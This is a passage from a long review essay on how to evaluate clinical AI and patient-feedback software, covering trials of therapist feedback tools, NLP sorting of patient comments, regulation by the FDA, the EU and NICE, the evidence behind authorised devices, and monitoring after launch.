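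The explanation that fits best is that a tool helps when it changes a decision that matters. PETRUSHKA changed which drug people took, and Delgadillo and colleagues' software changed how much therapy people got. In both cases the clinician had to make the choice anyway, and the tool's output arrived at that moment. The Berkshire practitioners learned that a client was unlikely to improve, but their main way of responding was still a written message of about 150 words every week or two. Hisler and colleagues also found that less than 1% of the variation in clients' results came from differences between practitioners, so warning the practitioner may do little to improve those results.

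This explanation comes from looking at a few very different trials after their results were known, and both positive trials have weaknesses that could have exaggerated the benefit. The Trier system is also a counterexample. It recommended a treatment strategy as well as giving warnings, and it had no effect on average, though its therapists often didn't follow the advice. The new decision also has to be better than the old one, since the Nigerian health workers changed more than half of their prescriptions with little improvement.

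A trial in a service like Berkshire's could test whether the problem was that practitioners had no useful way to act on a warning. It would randomise practitioners to work as usual, to see the predictions, or to see the predictions and be able to move a client straight to face-to-face therapy. If only the third group's clients did better, that would support this explanation. The trial would also need a fourth group of practitioners who could move the same number of clients without seeing any predictions, to check whether more therapy helps clients regardless of the predictions.

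## Tools that analyse patient comments

The trials so far tested tools that influence the care of one patient at a time. Software that sorts patients' comments for managers affects care less directly. Researchers have often tested how well it sorts comments but have rarely checked whether any service changed afterwards.

### From a comment to a ward meeting

Most of this software uses one or more of three methods. Sentiment analysis estimates whether a comment is positive or negative. The simplest versions score each word from a list, with "lovely" high and "rude" low, and combine the scores. Topic modelling finds groups of words that tend to appear in the same comments, such as "wait", "hours" and "pharmacy", and treats each group as a theme. The software isn't given the themes in advance, so a person has to name each one. Text classification uses a fixed list of themes. People label some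 comments by hand, and the software learns from these examples to label others.

*Automating Large-scale Health Care Service Feedback Analysis* (Alexander, Bahja and Butt, 2022) combined sentiment analysis and topic modelling on 51,845 reviews from the NHS website. The team scored each review from −1 to 1 with TextBlob, an off-the-shelf tool, then looked for themes in the good and bad reviews separately. They tried between 5 and 25 themes and chose the number partly by judging which results made sense, so another team could have got different themes from the same reviews. *Mapping online patient reviews onto a data-informed service-experience framework* avoided this by fixing five themes in advance and using an LLM only to sort reviews into them, which suits a ward that wants to compare one month with the next.

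In an invented example, a patient leaving a surgical ward types into a kiosk, "Nurses were lovely but nobody explained my new pills, and I waited four hours for them before I could go home." The software splits the comment into three statements, labels them as staff manner (positive), information (negative) and discharge (negative), and adds them to the ward's totals. The ward manager's monthly report then shows 18 negative statements about discharge, up from 9, with this comment printed underneath. At the team meeting, a nurse points out that doctors often write prescriptions on the morning the patient leaves, too late for the pharmacy's first round. The team asks the doctors to write them the evening before.

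The printed comment matters because the nurse couldn't have learned from a total of 18 that the delay was about medicines. A tool that gave the whole comment a single label might have filed it under staff manner and left the delay out of the report.

*Enriching the Value of Patient Experience Feedback* describes how researchers designed a dashboard using about 69,000 responses to the Friends and Family Test, an NHS survey that asks whether patients would recommend a service. They first sorted the comments into the eight themes of a national framework, plus some of their own, and marked each one as positive, negative or equivocal.

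### How well the software sorts

For *The Use of Natural Language Processing to Interpret Unstructured Patient Feedback* (2025), Feizollah, Lin and colleagues searched the literature in February 2024 and found 52 studies. An earlier review, published in 2021, had found 19. Of the 52 studies, 32 used sentiment analysis, 15 used topic modelling and 7 used text classification, with some using more than one method. Eleven used VADER, a free word-list tool.

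The review gives no overall accuracy figure because the studies differed too much in their methods, the comments they analysed and the measures they used. Several studies checked their software against the star ratings that came with the reviews. Agreement with the ratings shows that the software can distinguish satisfied patients from dissatisfied ones, but managers who have the star ratings can already do this without the software.

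Newer models are better than the older methods. In *Exploiting survey and online patient experience comments in general practice*, Norman, Storset and colleagues (2026) trained a Norwegian language model on hand-labelled comments about GPs and compared it with naive Bayes, an older method that judges a comment by its individual words. The table gives F1 scores.

| Type of comment | New model, survey comments | Naive Bayes, survey comments | New model, online reviews |
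|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 93% | 85% | 85% |
| Negative | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| Mixed | 78% | 56% | 88% |
| Neutral | 84% | 0% | 44% |

The last column comes from 200 online reviews, 50 of each type. The 44% for neutral reviews works out at the model and the human readers agreeing on only 14 of the 50. Norman and colleagues recommend dropping the neutral label for online reviews, which seems reasonable, since the model gave it to only 69 of 60,715.

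The researchers also tried an LLM without training it on any comments, and it scored 7% on the mixed survey comments. They used a small model that could run on their own secure computers because data-protection rules stopped them from sending comments to a commercial service. A larger LLM would probably do much better.

He, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Patient-Recognised Care Practices and Variation in Positive Feedback Content*, used LLMs to help sort 215,690 comments from a Chinese national survey. Their system scored an F1 of 96% across 13 care themes, measured against human coding of 600 comments. Of the 115,466 comments the software classed as positive, three-quarters said only that care was good, and 24% mentioned something specific that staff had done.

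### What services did with the results

Almost all of the 52 studies that Feizollah and colleagues reviewed said that analysing comments could improve care, but few described a concrete change. The clearest example is a system that analysed feedback from patients who had had MRI scans, so that clinical teams could step in before a problem got worse. The other examples are findings, and the review doesn't report that anyone had acted on them. One hospital learned that it could easily adjust the temperature of its waiting rooms, and an orthopaedic hospital learned that better patient rooms would probably please patients most. A study of four NHS trusts said the software freed staff to work on improvements, but gave no example.

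The DEPEND study looked at what happens when the reports reach staff. It aimed to make patients' comments more useful to services for people with long-term conditions, partly by using text mining to semi-automate the analysis (Sanders, Nahar and Small, 2020, *Digital methods to enhance the usefulness of patient experience data*). *Implementing a digital patient feedback system* (Ong, Hodgson and colleagues, 2020) follows the new system in a hospital trust's rheumatology clinic, a mental health trust and two general practices in England. Patients could type feedback at a kiosk or tablet in the waiting area, and the researchers gave teams short summaries, monthly at the rheumatology clinic.

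The rheumatology staff found the reports useful and discussed them in team meetings. They also asked for more specific questions, such as one about access, because the standard Friends and Family question gave them little to work on. But Ong and colleagues saw no significant change to any service during the study, which they attributed partly to its short length. The clearest change they describe was to the feedback system, where one practice improved the signs and instructions for its kiosk and more patients used it.

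The reasons had little to do with text mining. At one practice the kiosk crashed, and the receptionists agreed to check it regularly but never did. The practice manager said staff wouldn't take on extra work that was neither compulsory nor paid. Some hospital doctors thought asking patients for feedback straight after a consultation would bias the answers. In the mental health trust, a reorganisation and staff turnover pushed the project aside. One patient was called away for a blood test and had to retype her comment because the page had gone when she got back.

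The other practice did much better. A senior GP and the practice manager wanted the system to work, and two members of the practice's patient group helped people use the kiosk. The group agreed to continue after the study ended.

Shankar and Yip (2025), in *Transforming Patient Feedback Into Actionable Insights Through Natural Language Processing*, report more action. They analysed 92,578 comments left in 2023 at Alexandra Hospital in Singapore and discussed the results in three workshops with 28 staff, managers and patient representatives. The hospital then started five projects:

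- text messages that tell patients when their appointment is near, so that they can leave the waiting area
- communication training for staff
- clearer bills and cost estimates before procedures
- quieter, more comfortable pilot wards
- a choice between digital and face-to-face service

These are real changes, but their effect on patients is uncertain. Shankar and Yip report an 18% rise in satisfaction with waiting times, a 15% improvement in ratings of communication with doctors and a 23% fall in complaints about bills. They give no comparison group, starting figures or measurement dates for any of these results. Waiting and billing had the worst scores at the start, so regression to the mean could explain part of the gain. They also report improvements from the other two projects but give no figures. The hospital may have been able to identify long waits and confusing bills as problems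 without the software.

Managers can act on comments without any machine analysis. Peruzzo, Vainieri and De Rosis (2025), in *Enhancing Learning Systems in Using Patient Experience Data*, surveyed staff in two Italian regions where an online platform shows continuously updated patient survey results and the original comments. Of the 189 people who replied, 167 (88%) had used the data. The share among all staff is probably lower, because only about one in five of those invited replied, and people who use the data are more likely to answer a survey about it.

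About 36% of the actions described were aimed at staff, such as training or meetings to read comments together, and 35% concerned comfort, such as posters about keeping quiet at night. Doctors at one hospital now state in the discharge letter when antibiotics were not needed, after a patient who didn't need them complained of getting none. Other wards pinned up patients' praise to encourage staff.

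Most of the benefits were expected rather than observed. One team hoped to raise parents' ratings of emotional support and communication on a neonatal ward by 15–20%. About half of the respondents said they would judge their action by the same patient survey that had prompted it, and 9% didn't know how anyone would evaluate it. Among the 22 people who had never used the data, the most common barriers were unfamiliarity with it and lack of training.

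Even when every ward routinely receives feedback, patients' experiences may improve little. According to *Six years of measuring patient experiences in Belgium*, all 44 participating hospitals passed survey results to their nursing wards, but patients' experiences improved only slightly over the six years.

### Sarcasm, mixed comments and rare complaints

Tools that judge sentiment from individual words handle sarcasm badly. The only strongly emotional word in "Lovely to spend the night in a corridor" is positive. Shankar and Yip checked 1,000 comments by hand and found that their sentiment analysis, which relied on TextBlob, was right for 78% of them overall, 86% of the clearly positive ones and 68% of the ambiguous ones.

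Other results suggest that TextBlob missed many complaints. It rated 5.8% of all comments as negative, but a separate classifier labelled 18.8% as complaints. If the classifier was right, TextBlob rated at least 12,000 complaints as neutral or positive. The ten themes weren't convincing either. Each covered between 9.9% and 10.2% of the comments, and real concerns are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The top word in one theme was "x000d", a code left over from a spreadsheet file.

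Mixed comments made up more than a quarter of both the survey comments and the online reviews in the Norwegian study. A tool that can only label a comment positive or negative will hide either the praise or the complaint in a mixed one. Alexander and colleagues used patients' star ratings as their standard for testing but excluded reviews rated 3 or 4 out of 6, so the test missed many of the hardest reviews.

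A more dangerous problem is that topic modelling can miss a grave complaint because it is rare. It builds themes from words that many patients use, so if only one patient in a year writes that a nurse gave her someone else's injection, no theme will form around it. Alexander and colleagues also dropped every review in which no single theme accounted for at least half of the content, which could easily exclude unusual events. These omissions matter because patients can notice problems that staff don't report. *An Intelligent System for Classifying Patient Complaints Using Machine Learning* points out that complaints can reveal problems missed by incident reports and reviews of deaths.

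A tool can have high accuracy and still miss comments that describe safety risks. For example, a hospital might receive 5,000 comments in a month, of which 50 describe a safety risk, such as a wrong medicine or an ignored alarm.

| Invented example | Safety reports | Other comments | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |
| Right label | 10 | 4,740 | 4,750 (95%) |
| Wrong label | 40 | 210 | 250 (5%) |

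The software is 95% accurate but misses 80% of the safety reports.

The hospital could add a separate safety filter, set to accept many false alarms. If the filter caught 45 of the 50 reports and wrongly flagged 5% of the other comments, someone would have to read about 293 comments a month. At a minute each, that takes about five hours, compared with roughly 42 hours to read all 5,000 at half a minute each. Only 15% of the flags would be right, but each false alarm takes only a minute to read. Someone should read the flagged comments every day, since a monthly report is too slow if a ward is giving out the wrong medicine.

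Before relying on the filter, staff would need to read at least one full month of comments themselves. Even then, if the filter caught 45 of 50 relevant comments, its true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 79% and 96%.

These tools can analyse only the comments that patients write, and many patients write none. In the main sample of the Norwegian survey, 7,912 of the 18,861 invited patients answered, and 1,632 wrote a comment, about 9% of those invited. On the NHS website, only 18% of the services that patients could review received any reviews in two years. Staff in the DEPEND study said that some mental health patients were too unwell to give feedback or were suspicious of digital devices.

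If patients who speak little English leave few comments, a ward with many such patients could get a positive report while treating them badly. Reports should show the number of comments per 100 discharges for each patient group, and services should collect some feedback in person or by phone. Patients in the DEPEND study also asked for spoken and paper options.

### Randomising wards

No published trial seems to have randomised wards to receive machine-analysed comments. In October 2026, He and colleagues were still calling for intervention studies of sorted feedback. Two similar trials tested ordinary patient feedback.

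In *Facilitated patient experience feedback can improve nursing care*, Reeves, West and Barron (2013) randomised 18 wards in two London hospital trusts to three groups of six. The first group carried on as usual. In the second, every nurse received a letter with the ward's survey results and patients' written comments. The third received the same letters and also had meetings where the researchers went through the results with staff. Over two years, 4,236 patients returned questionnaires, and the researchers turned the answers to 20 questions into a nursing score from 0 to 100.

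The score fell by about 0.4 points a month on both the usual-care wards and the wards that had only letters, but stayed about level on the wards with meetings. Over 18 months, the estimated difference between the wards with meetings and the usual-care wards was 8.3 points, with a margin of error of 7.2. The evidence is weak, because one trust stopped after three surveys and the researchers struggled to find clear examples of nurses doing anything differently. But it suggests that sending wards reports without time to discuss them is unlikely to help.

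Reeves and colleagues calculated that a full trial would need 15 wards per group to detect a difference of 1.3 points, which looks far too few. They seem to have used the spread of ward averages (6.5 points) in a formula that needs the spread of individual patients' scores (about 18 points). With a spread of 18 points, 15 wards per group could detect only differences of about 3.3 points or more.

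The larger trial, PRASE, covered 33 wards for 12 months (Buckley, Cocks and colleagues, 2015, *Outcomes to measure patient safety*). Patients answered 44 questions about the safety of their care and could report particular concerns. According to *Can patient involvement improve patient safety?*, staff on the wards with feedback met to discuss a report of the results and agree on actions, and went through this cycle twice. The two main outcomes were a routine monthly measure of harm and the patients' answers about safety. Neither improved significantly more than on the comparison wards.

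A trial of comment-sorting software could follow a similar design. For example, a group of hospitals could randomise 48 wards, all of which would collect comments as before. On half of the wards, the manager would also receive a monthly report with the software's themes and the original comments, plus 45 minutes of paid time to go through it with colleagues.

| Measure | How researchers collect it |
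|---|---|
| Reading | Whether each meeting took place, who came and how long it lasted |
| Actions | A log on every ward, with a visit three months later to see whether each change has lasted |
| Patients' experience (main outcome) | A postal survey of randomly chosen patients, before the trial and after 12 months |
| Complaints | Formal complaints per 1,000 discharges, with seriousness graded by people who don't know the ward's group |

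The comparison wards need a log too, because they will also make changes. The main outcome comes from a separate survey because the software shouldn't be used to measure its own success, and because wards that receive reports may encourage happy patients to comment. Complaints are harder to interpret, since patients may complain more once they believe someone is listening. The number of serious complaints is probably more informative than the total. Staff would check comments from all 48 wards for urgent safety problems, so the trial wouldn't withhold a warning from anyone.

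A trial with 24 wards per group has an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference in the nursing score if 45 patients per ward return the survey and scores within a ward are as similar as in Reeves and colleagues' trial (an intra-cluster correlation of 0.02).

This design can't separate the effect of the software from the effect of the meetings. A third group of wards could spend the same 45 minutes on 30 randomly chosen comments, without the software. If those wards did equally well, a hospital could keep the meetings and save the licence fee. But the difference between the two kinds of meeting is likely to be small, and detecting a 2-point difference would take more than 50 wards in each group.

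## How much evidence to require before launch

Most people would want more than accuracy tests before launching a tool that affects treatment, but they disagree about what else to require. Some researchers want randomised trials that measure patients' health. Others think such trials are too slow for software that changes every few months, and prefer adaptive trials or a gradual release with close monitoring. The amount of evidence required could also depend on how much harm the tool could do.

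### Trials or monitoring

*Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, argues for trials because observational data, though good enough to build a model and test it for the first time, can't definitively show that using it helps patients. For example, a change in the mix of patients could account for some of the fall in deaths at the RWJBarnabas hospitals.

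Randomised trials of AI are clearly possible. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found 86 published up to November 2023, and 70 of them had a favourable main result. The median trial had 359 patients, and Han and colleagues think publication bias is likely. The success rate is much higher than in trials of feedback tools, probably because the AI trials tested something easier to achieve. The main outcome in 46 of the 86 trials was diagnostic performance, such as how many polyps a doctor found, and in only 15 trials was it patients' behaviour or symptoms. A rule that required only a randomised trial would therefore let through many tools with no evidence about health.

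Fosset and colleagues argue against conventional trials. A trial usually takes a year or more, and by the end the developers may have replaced the model. Medical practice can also change in the meantime. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, so a sepsis trial running at the time would have had an outdated outcome definition before it finished. Results from one hospital also may not hold in another. Software for detecting diabetic eye disease matched specialists on stored images, but in Thai clinics, poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out. This last point seems to me a reason to test in more places rather than to test less.

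Some researchers prefer adaptive platform trials, which run continuously under one protocol. Investigators add new versions of the model as extra groups and drop old ones according to rules set in advance. Several versions can share one usual-care group, which reduces the number of patients needed.

A platform trial is less help when outcomes are rare. Suppose 2.0% of patients have a treatment failure under usual care, 1.8% with version 1 of a tool and 1.6% with version 2. Comparing version 2 with usual care takes about 17,000 patients per group, before allowing for clustering. Comparing the two versions takes about 66,000 per group, because the difference is half as large. The trial can show that the current version beats usual care, but it will rarely show which of two good versions is better.

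Fosset and colleagues want a trial before launch for a new or high-risk model whose benefit is unproven. They would allow monitoring alone for low-risk models that have already performed well and consistently elsewhere. They limit their proposals to software that predicts risks. They consider their framework necessary but insufficient for tools based on LLMs, which can give different answers to the same question, making it harder to define what a trial is testing.

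Scaling the evidence to the risk is the most sensible of these positions, but someone has to judge the risk, and a supplier has an interest in saying that its product only supports the clinician. A service can judge the risk itself by asking what would happen to a patient if the output were wrong, and whether anyone could realistically notice in time.

### What the Kenyan trial says about speed

The model tested in the AI Consult trial at Penda Health appears to have been superseded before the results came out. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025 and published the results on 26 June 2026. By then, OpenAI had released much stronger models than GPT-4o, the model the tool used. The researchers call the results a "temporal benchmark" rather than a fixed estimate of what the technology can do.

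Enrolment and follow-up took only 14 weeks, and publication came 11 months after follow-up ended. The paper cites simulations based on initial results that other researchers had sent by 25 July 2025, nine days after the last patient enrolled. Randomisation therefore did not cause most of the delay, and an observational study that went through the same reviews would have been just as late. A service that runs its own trial can act on the results as soon as it has them.

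The bigger obstacle was the number of patients needed. In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, estimates that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many would take more than three years at the trial's pace of about 113 patients a day. Penda sees over 1,000 patients a day, so a trial that collected outcomes from all of them as part of ordinary care could reach that number in about five months. It would also have to include other clinics, because Penda alone has too few clinicians.

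Mateen, chief AI officer at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored the trial, is working to introduce the tool in other countries. This is defensible because the tool costs 4 cents a patient and showed no sign of serious harm. Patients in those countries will probably get a different model from the one in the trial, but some of the findings should still apply to them.

| Finding in the Kenyan trial | Does it carry over to a new model? | What to check |
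|---|---|---|
| About 2% of patients have a treatment failure | Yes, in similar clinics | The local failure rate |
| Automatic alerts fit into a visit | Yes, if the new model is as fast | Response times in the clinic |
| Clinicians fully followed about a fifth of red alerts | Partly | Responses in the first weeks after the change |
| Notes improved more than treatment | Probably | A sample of patients, seen by a second clinician |
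| Reviewers approved of 92% of red alerts | No | The new model's alerts on the same notes |
| 11 of 1,000 red alerts were unsafe | No | The kinds of mistake as well as the number |

The first row limits what any model can achieve, since some of those few failures would have happened whatever the clinician did.

Findings about how clinicians use a tool depend more on its design than on its model. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* studied the first version of AI Consult, which clinicians activated with a button. Its results are weak evidence about the automatic version, although both used models from the GPT-4 family. Penda's study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), likewise attributes its results to the redesign and the coaching, so a clinic that installed a better model without them could easily do worse.

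Accuracy has to be measured again when the underlying model changes. Penda tuned its red alerts to GPT-4o, and another model could apply the same instructions more strictly and interrupt clinicians twice as often. A stronger model's mistakes may also be rarer and harder to spot, and clinicians used to good advice may stop checking it.

Much of this work is quick. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release anonymised notes, the tool's replies and the reviewers' scores for 2,000 visits. A developer could run a new model on those notes and have physicians compare its replies with the old ones, without knowing which model wrote which. The comparison would take only weeks. It couldn't show how clinicians would respond to the new replies, so the first weeks of live use would still need close monitoring.

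### What regulators require

In the United States, a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, removed several kinds of health software from the legal definition of a medical device. One exclusion covers administrative support for a healthcare facility, which should include a dashboard that sorts comments for managers. Another covers decision support for health professionals. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), where they work, applies its four conditions:

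1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It gives a professional recommendations and leaves the decision to them.
4. It lets the professional review the reasons for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions in January 2026. Critics, including the chairman of the Senate's health committee, had argued that its 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the law, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Software that proposes a single option instead of a list still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software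 meets the other conditions. The current guidance, reproduced in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced a version issued three weeks earlier. It describes the agency's thinking and is not legally binding.

On 7 January, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026).

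Urgency still matters under the fourth condition because, as Faruq and Deoras point out, people in a hurry have less time to consider other information and are more likely to over-rely on the software. A program that estimates someone's future risk of heart disease can therefore avoid enforcement, but one that predicts a heart attack or stroke in the next 24 hours can't. Software that analyzes a patient's record and warns of sepsis is a device.

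By these rules, a tool that predicts from questionnaires whether a therapy client will improve could probably stay outside FDA enforcement, but only if the therapist can see what the prediction is based on. If the tool showed only "unlikely to improve", the therapist would find the prediction hard to review. If it analyses the sound of the client's voice, the FDA might treat the recording as a signal. A ranked list of antidepressants fits the third condition well. However, the exclusion covers only software for professionals, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes that the agency's existing device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers. The status of a recommender that doctor and patient use together is therefore less clear.

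Europe is stricter. EU device rules generally require an outside body to assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it goes on sale, and the AI Act of 2024 classes AI in such products as high-risk. Suppliers of high-risk AI must plan for updates, document them and keep overseeing the product after launch. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date for these products, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028, so suppliers should check which date applies.

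In England, software with a medical purpose has to meet medical device law. NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, also publishes an evidence standards framework for digital tools, which it extended to AI in 2022. The framework is advice to buyers and suppliers, not a legal requirement. It sorts tools into three tiers by what they do. Software that helps to run a service is in the lowest tier, and software that guides treatment is in the highest, where suppliers have to show that the tool is effective. NICE can also recommend that the NHS use a promising product for a limited time while its supplier collects the missing evidence.

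A tool's legal status is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. Choosing an antidepressant for someone to take for the next six months is a serious decision, but American law may not count the software that ranks the options as a medical device. Kenya's regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so device law there did not require the tool's trial, which is the largest in this field.

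### The evidence behind authorised devices

Authorisation doesn't guarantee evidence about patient outcomes either. Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, under which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025.

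| Devices | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised by the FDA | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| With results on the trial register | 12 | 0.9% |
| With a paper in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Tested on outcomes such as death, serious illness or quality of life | 3 | 0.2% |

The paper describes all 34 trials as prospective, although its breakdown lists four as retrospective. The main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure in 28 of the 34 trials, and companies sponsored 32.

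The count of devices tested on patients' outcomes is probably too low. The researchers found the trials through links in FDA summary documents, some of which they couldn't read in full, and they didn't search systematically for unregistered studies. They also didn't compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, so they can't say whether AI is worse than the rest of the industry. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices, and a program that measures the size of a nodule on a scan may not need a trial that counts deaths. Even if the true number were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of the devices. The count also leaves out feedback tools that device law doesn't cover.

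Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, compared recall rates among 903 devices with and without a clinical performance study. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a study and 2.6% of those with one. The gap shrank a lot after the researchers adjusted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported problems, they estimated that the chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, but the uncertainty around each estimate is far larger than the difference between them.

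Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43, was that people didn't use the software as its maker expected. An accuracy test would probably have missed these problems.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of evidence: tests on varied stored data before authorisation, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of authorisation, and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. The order is sensible, but the number of patients needed depends on the outcome and the size of the effect. A trial of 2,000 is about the right size to detect the average effect of older feedback systems on depression scores. If 2.0% of treatments fail without the tool, a trial of that size could reliably detect a reduction only if the tool cut the rate to about 0.6%.

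### Minimum evidence for four tools

The following minimums are a judgment based on the trials so far, and a service could reasonably ask for more.

| Tool | Before anyone relies on it | Before it becomes routine |
|---|---|---|
| Comment dashboard | Staff label a full month of the service's own comments and compare, counting safety reports separately | A log of what managers changed because of it |
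| Feedback to therapists | A silent trial, then close observation of a few practitioners using it | A trial that randomises practitioners in several services and measures clients' symptoms |
| Treatment recommender | A randomised trial against clinicians' usual choices that measures patients' outcomes, plus a silent check on local patients | Continued tracking of outcomes and of how often clinicians reject the advice |
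| Urgent alert | Authorisation where the law requires it, and a silent trial in each hospital with limits on missed cases and alarms per shift | Launch in random order across wards or hospitals, counting deaths among all admitted patients |

When a comment dashboard files a comment under the wrong topic, the mistake rarely hurts anyone, and a manager can always read the original. The serious risk is missing a safety report, so missed safety reports are counted separately. A trial on patients would cost far more than the software.

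**Feedback to therapists.** The therapist can ignore a wrong warning, so the likely harm is modest: wasted time, discouragement, or less attention to clients predicted to recover. The likely benefit is also modest, and the Berkshire trial found none overall. It is therefore reasonable to start using the tool while testing it, as long as some practitioners start later. The test has to include several services. With an intra-cluster correlation of 0.04, each group in a service with 20 practitioners would provide no more information than 250 independent clients, however many clients the service treated. That is about a third of what the service needs to detect an effect of 0.15.

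The treatment recommender needs a trial before launch because it changes what patients receive, and nobody would notice if it did so badly. Many people don't get better on their first antidepressant, so if the recommender made slightly worse choices than doctors, the resulting failures would look normal. Stored records can't settle whether its choices are worse. Cost is a weak objection, since the PETRUSHKA trial needed 540 patients and Delgadillo and colleagues' trial recruited 951. A supplier who says its recommender has become too advanced for a trial of that size should have to explain why.

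**Urgent alert.** A hospital can switch on a sepsis alert without a finished trial, though a drug recommender needs one. Nurses keep taking observations after the alert arrives, so it adds to the existing safeguards rather than replacing them. Deaths are also so rare that a trial needs tens of thousands of patients, which is feasible only by launching the alert in many wards or hospitals. If they get the alert in random order, the launch itself serves as the trial. A silent trial has to come first because a faulty alert can do harm within hours. The Epic sepsis model, which hundreds of American hospitals had adopted, missed 67% of patients with sepsis in an independent evaluation while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Once a trial elsewhere has shown that an alert saves lives, a new hospital could rely on a silent trial and monitoring, provided its staff respond to alerts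 as staff did in the trial.

### What must be ready on launch day

The tool needs an owner, one named person with the authority to switch it off without waiting for a committee, and a deputy for nights and holidays. Fosset and colleagues recommend a team made up of a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a regulatory specialist and a patient representative. That suits a hospital group, but a small therapy service will have to share some of these people with its neighbours. Published checklists give limited help with these arrangements. *Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI* (2026) reviewed 46 frameworks and found that only about a quarter dealt with human oversight and a third with how to govern a system that changes.

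For every output, the service should log the time, the data the model received, the exact version of the model and its instructions, what the clinician saw and what they did next. Versions are easy to lose track of. The Kenyan paper lists its model as the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but enrolment began in April, so either the version changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

The team should write down the thresholds for switching the tool off before launch, when nobody has to defend a disappointing result. For a tool like AI Consult, physicians could review 100 randomly chosen red alerts a month. If 92% are normally appropriate, the team could pause the tool whenever fewer than 85 are. This rule would cause a needless pause about once in 170 months, and if the true rate fell to 80%, it would trigger a pause in about seven months out of eight. A confirmed case of serious harm should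 trigger a review the same day, regardless of the monthly results. The Kenyan trial had an independent safety board that could recommend suspending the tool, and the researchers had to report every serious event to the board within 48 hours.

A pause can be partial. Fosset and colleagues give the example of a hospital that turns off sepsis alerts only for patients aged 70 and over, because the model's predictions have drifted for that group. Staff have to know the alerts are off, or they may take the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient is at low risk.

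Choosing what to monitor is difficult. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, found 39 publications on monitoring methods, only nine of which described a method that had been tested or used in clinical practice. Some methods watch for changes in the data going into the model, such as a sudden rise in patients' average age. These give an early warning, but they don't show whether the model's performance has changed.

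The first year after authorisation deserves the most attention. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a study of 950 authorised AI devices in which 6% were recalled, nearly half of them within a year.

The service should insist that the supplier keep the model fixed until both sides agree to a change. It also helps to decide in advance which tests each kind of change needs. Correcting the predicted probabilities may need only a check on recent local data, while replacing the underlying LLM needs a new silent run and a review of the new model's mistakes. If an update changes who sees the output or what they are supposed to do with it, the service should treat the updated version as a new tool, because the old findings on uptake no longer apply. The FDA has a formal version of this, the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer specifies its planned changes to a device in advance.

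In Fosset and colleagues' example, the updated sepsis model runs silently for seven days before it goes live. A week is long enough to find a broken data connection but too short to estimate accuracy precisely. If 20 patients develop sepsis that week and the model catches 16, its true sensitivity could be 18 points higher or lower than the observed 80%.

A service needs a comparison group to find out whether the tool helps, and it loses that group once every clinician has the tool. Launching with a randomly chosen half of clinicians provides one and only requires the rest to wait. After that trial ends, the service still needs a small group of patients for whom the tool runs without showing clinicians its feedback, so that it can measure accuracy properly.

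### Predictions that change their own outcomes

A service can badly misjudge a tool that works, because a warning that helps prevent a client's decline looks like a false alarm in the records. In an invented example, a tool flags 100 of 1,000 therapy clients as likely to get worse, and 60 of them would without any action. The therapists act on the flags and prevent half of these 60 cases. The records then show 70 false alarms, although only 40 of the flags were wrong.

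| Invented example | Flags hidden | Flags shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged clients who get worse | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Other clients who get worse | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of flags that come true | 60% | 30% |
| Share of worsening clients whom the tool flagged | 75% | 60% |

The software is the same in both columns, and 30 fewer clients got worse when therapists saw the flags. A manager who looked only at the right-hand column after launch would think the tool had lost half its accuracy. If the service had a rule to switch the tool off when fewer than 50% of flagged clients got worse, it would drop the tool because therapists had used the flags to help clients.

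Retraining can do more damage. Suppose the developers update the model with records from after the launch, in which clients with warning signs did fairly well because therapists gave them extra help. The new model learns to treat the warning signs as harmless and stops flagging these clients, so they lose the extra help and start getting worse again. Fosset and colleagues call this a feedback loop failure.

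A tool's measured accuracy can rise while it does harm. If a therapist reads "unlikely to improve" and gives up on the client, the prediction comes true and counts as correct. A rise or fall in accuracy after launch is therefore not enough to show whether the tool is helping.

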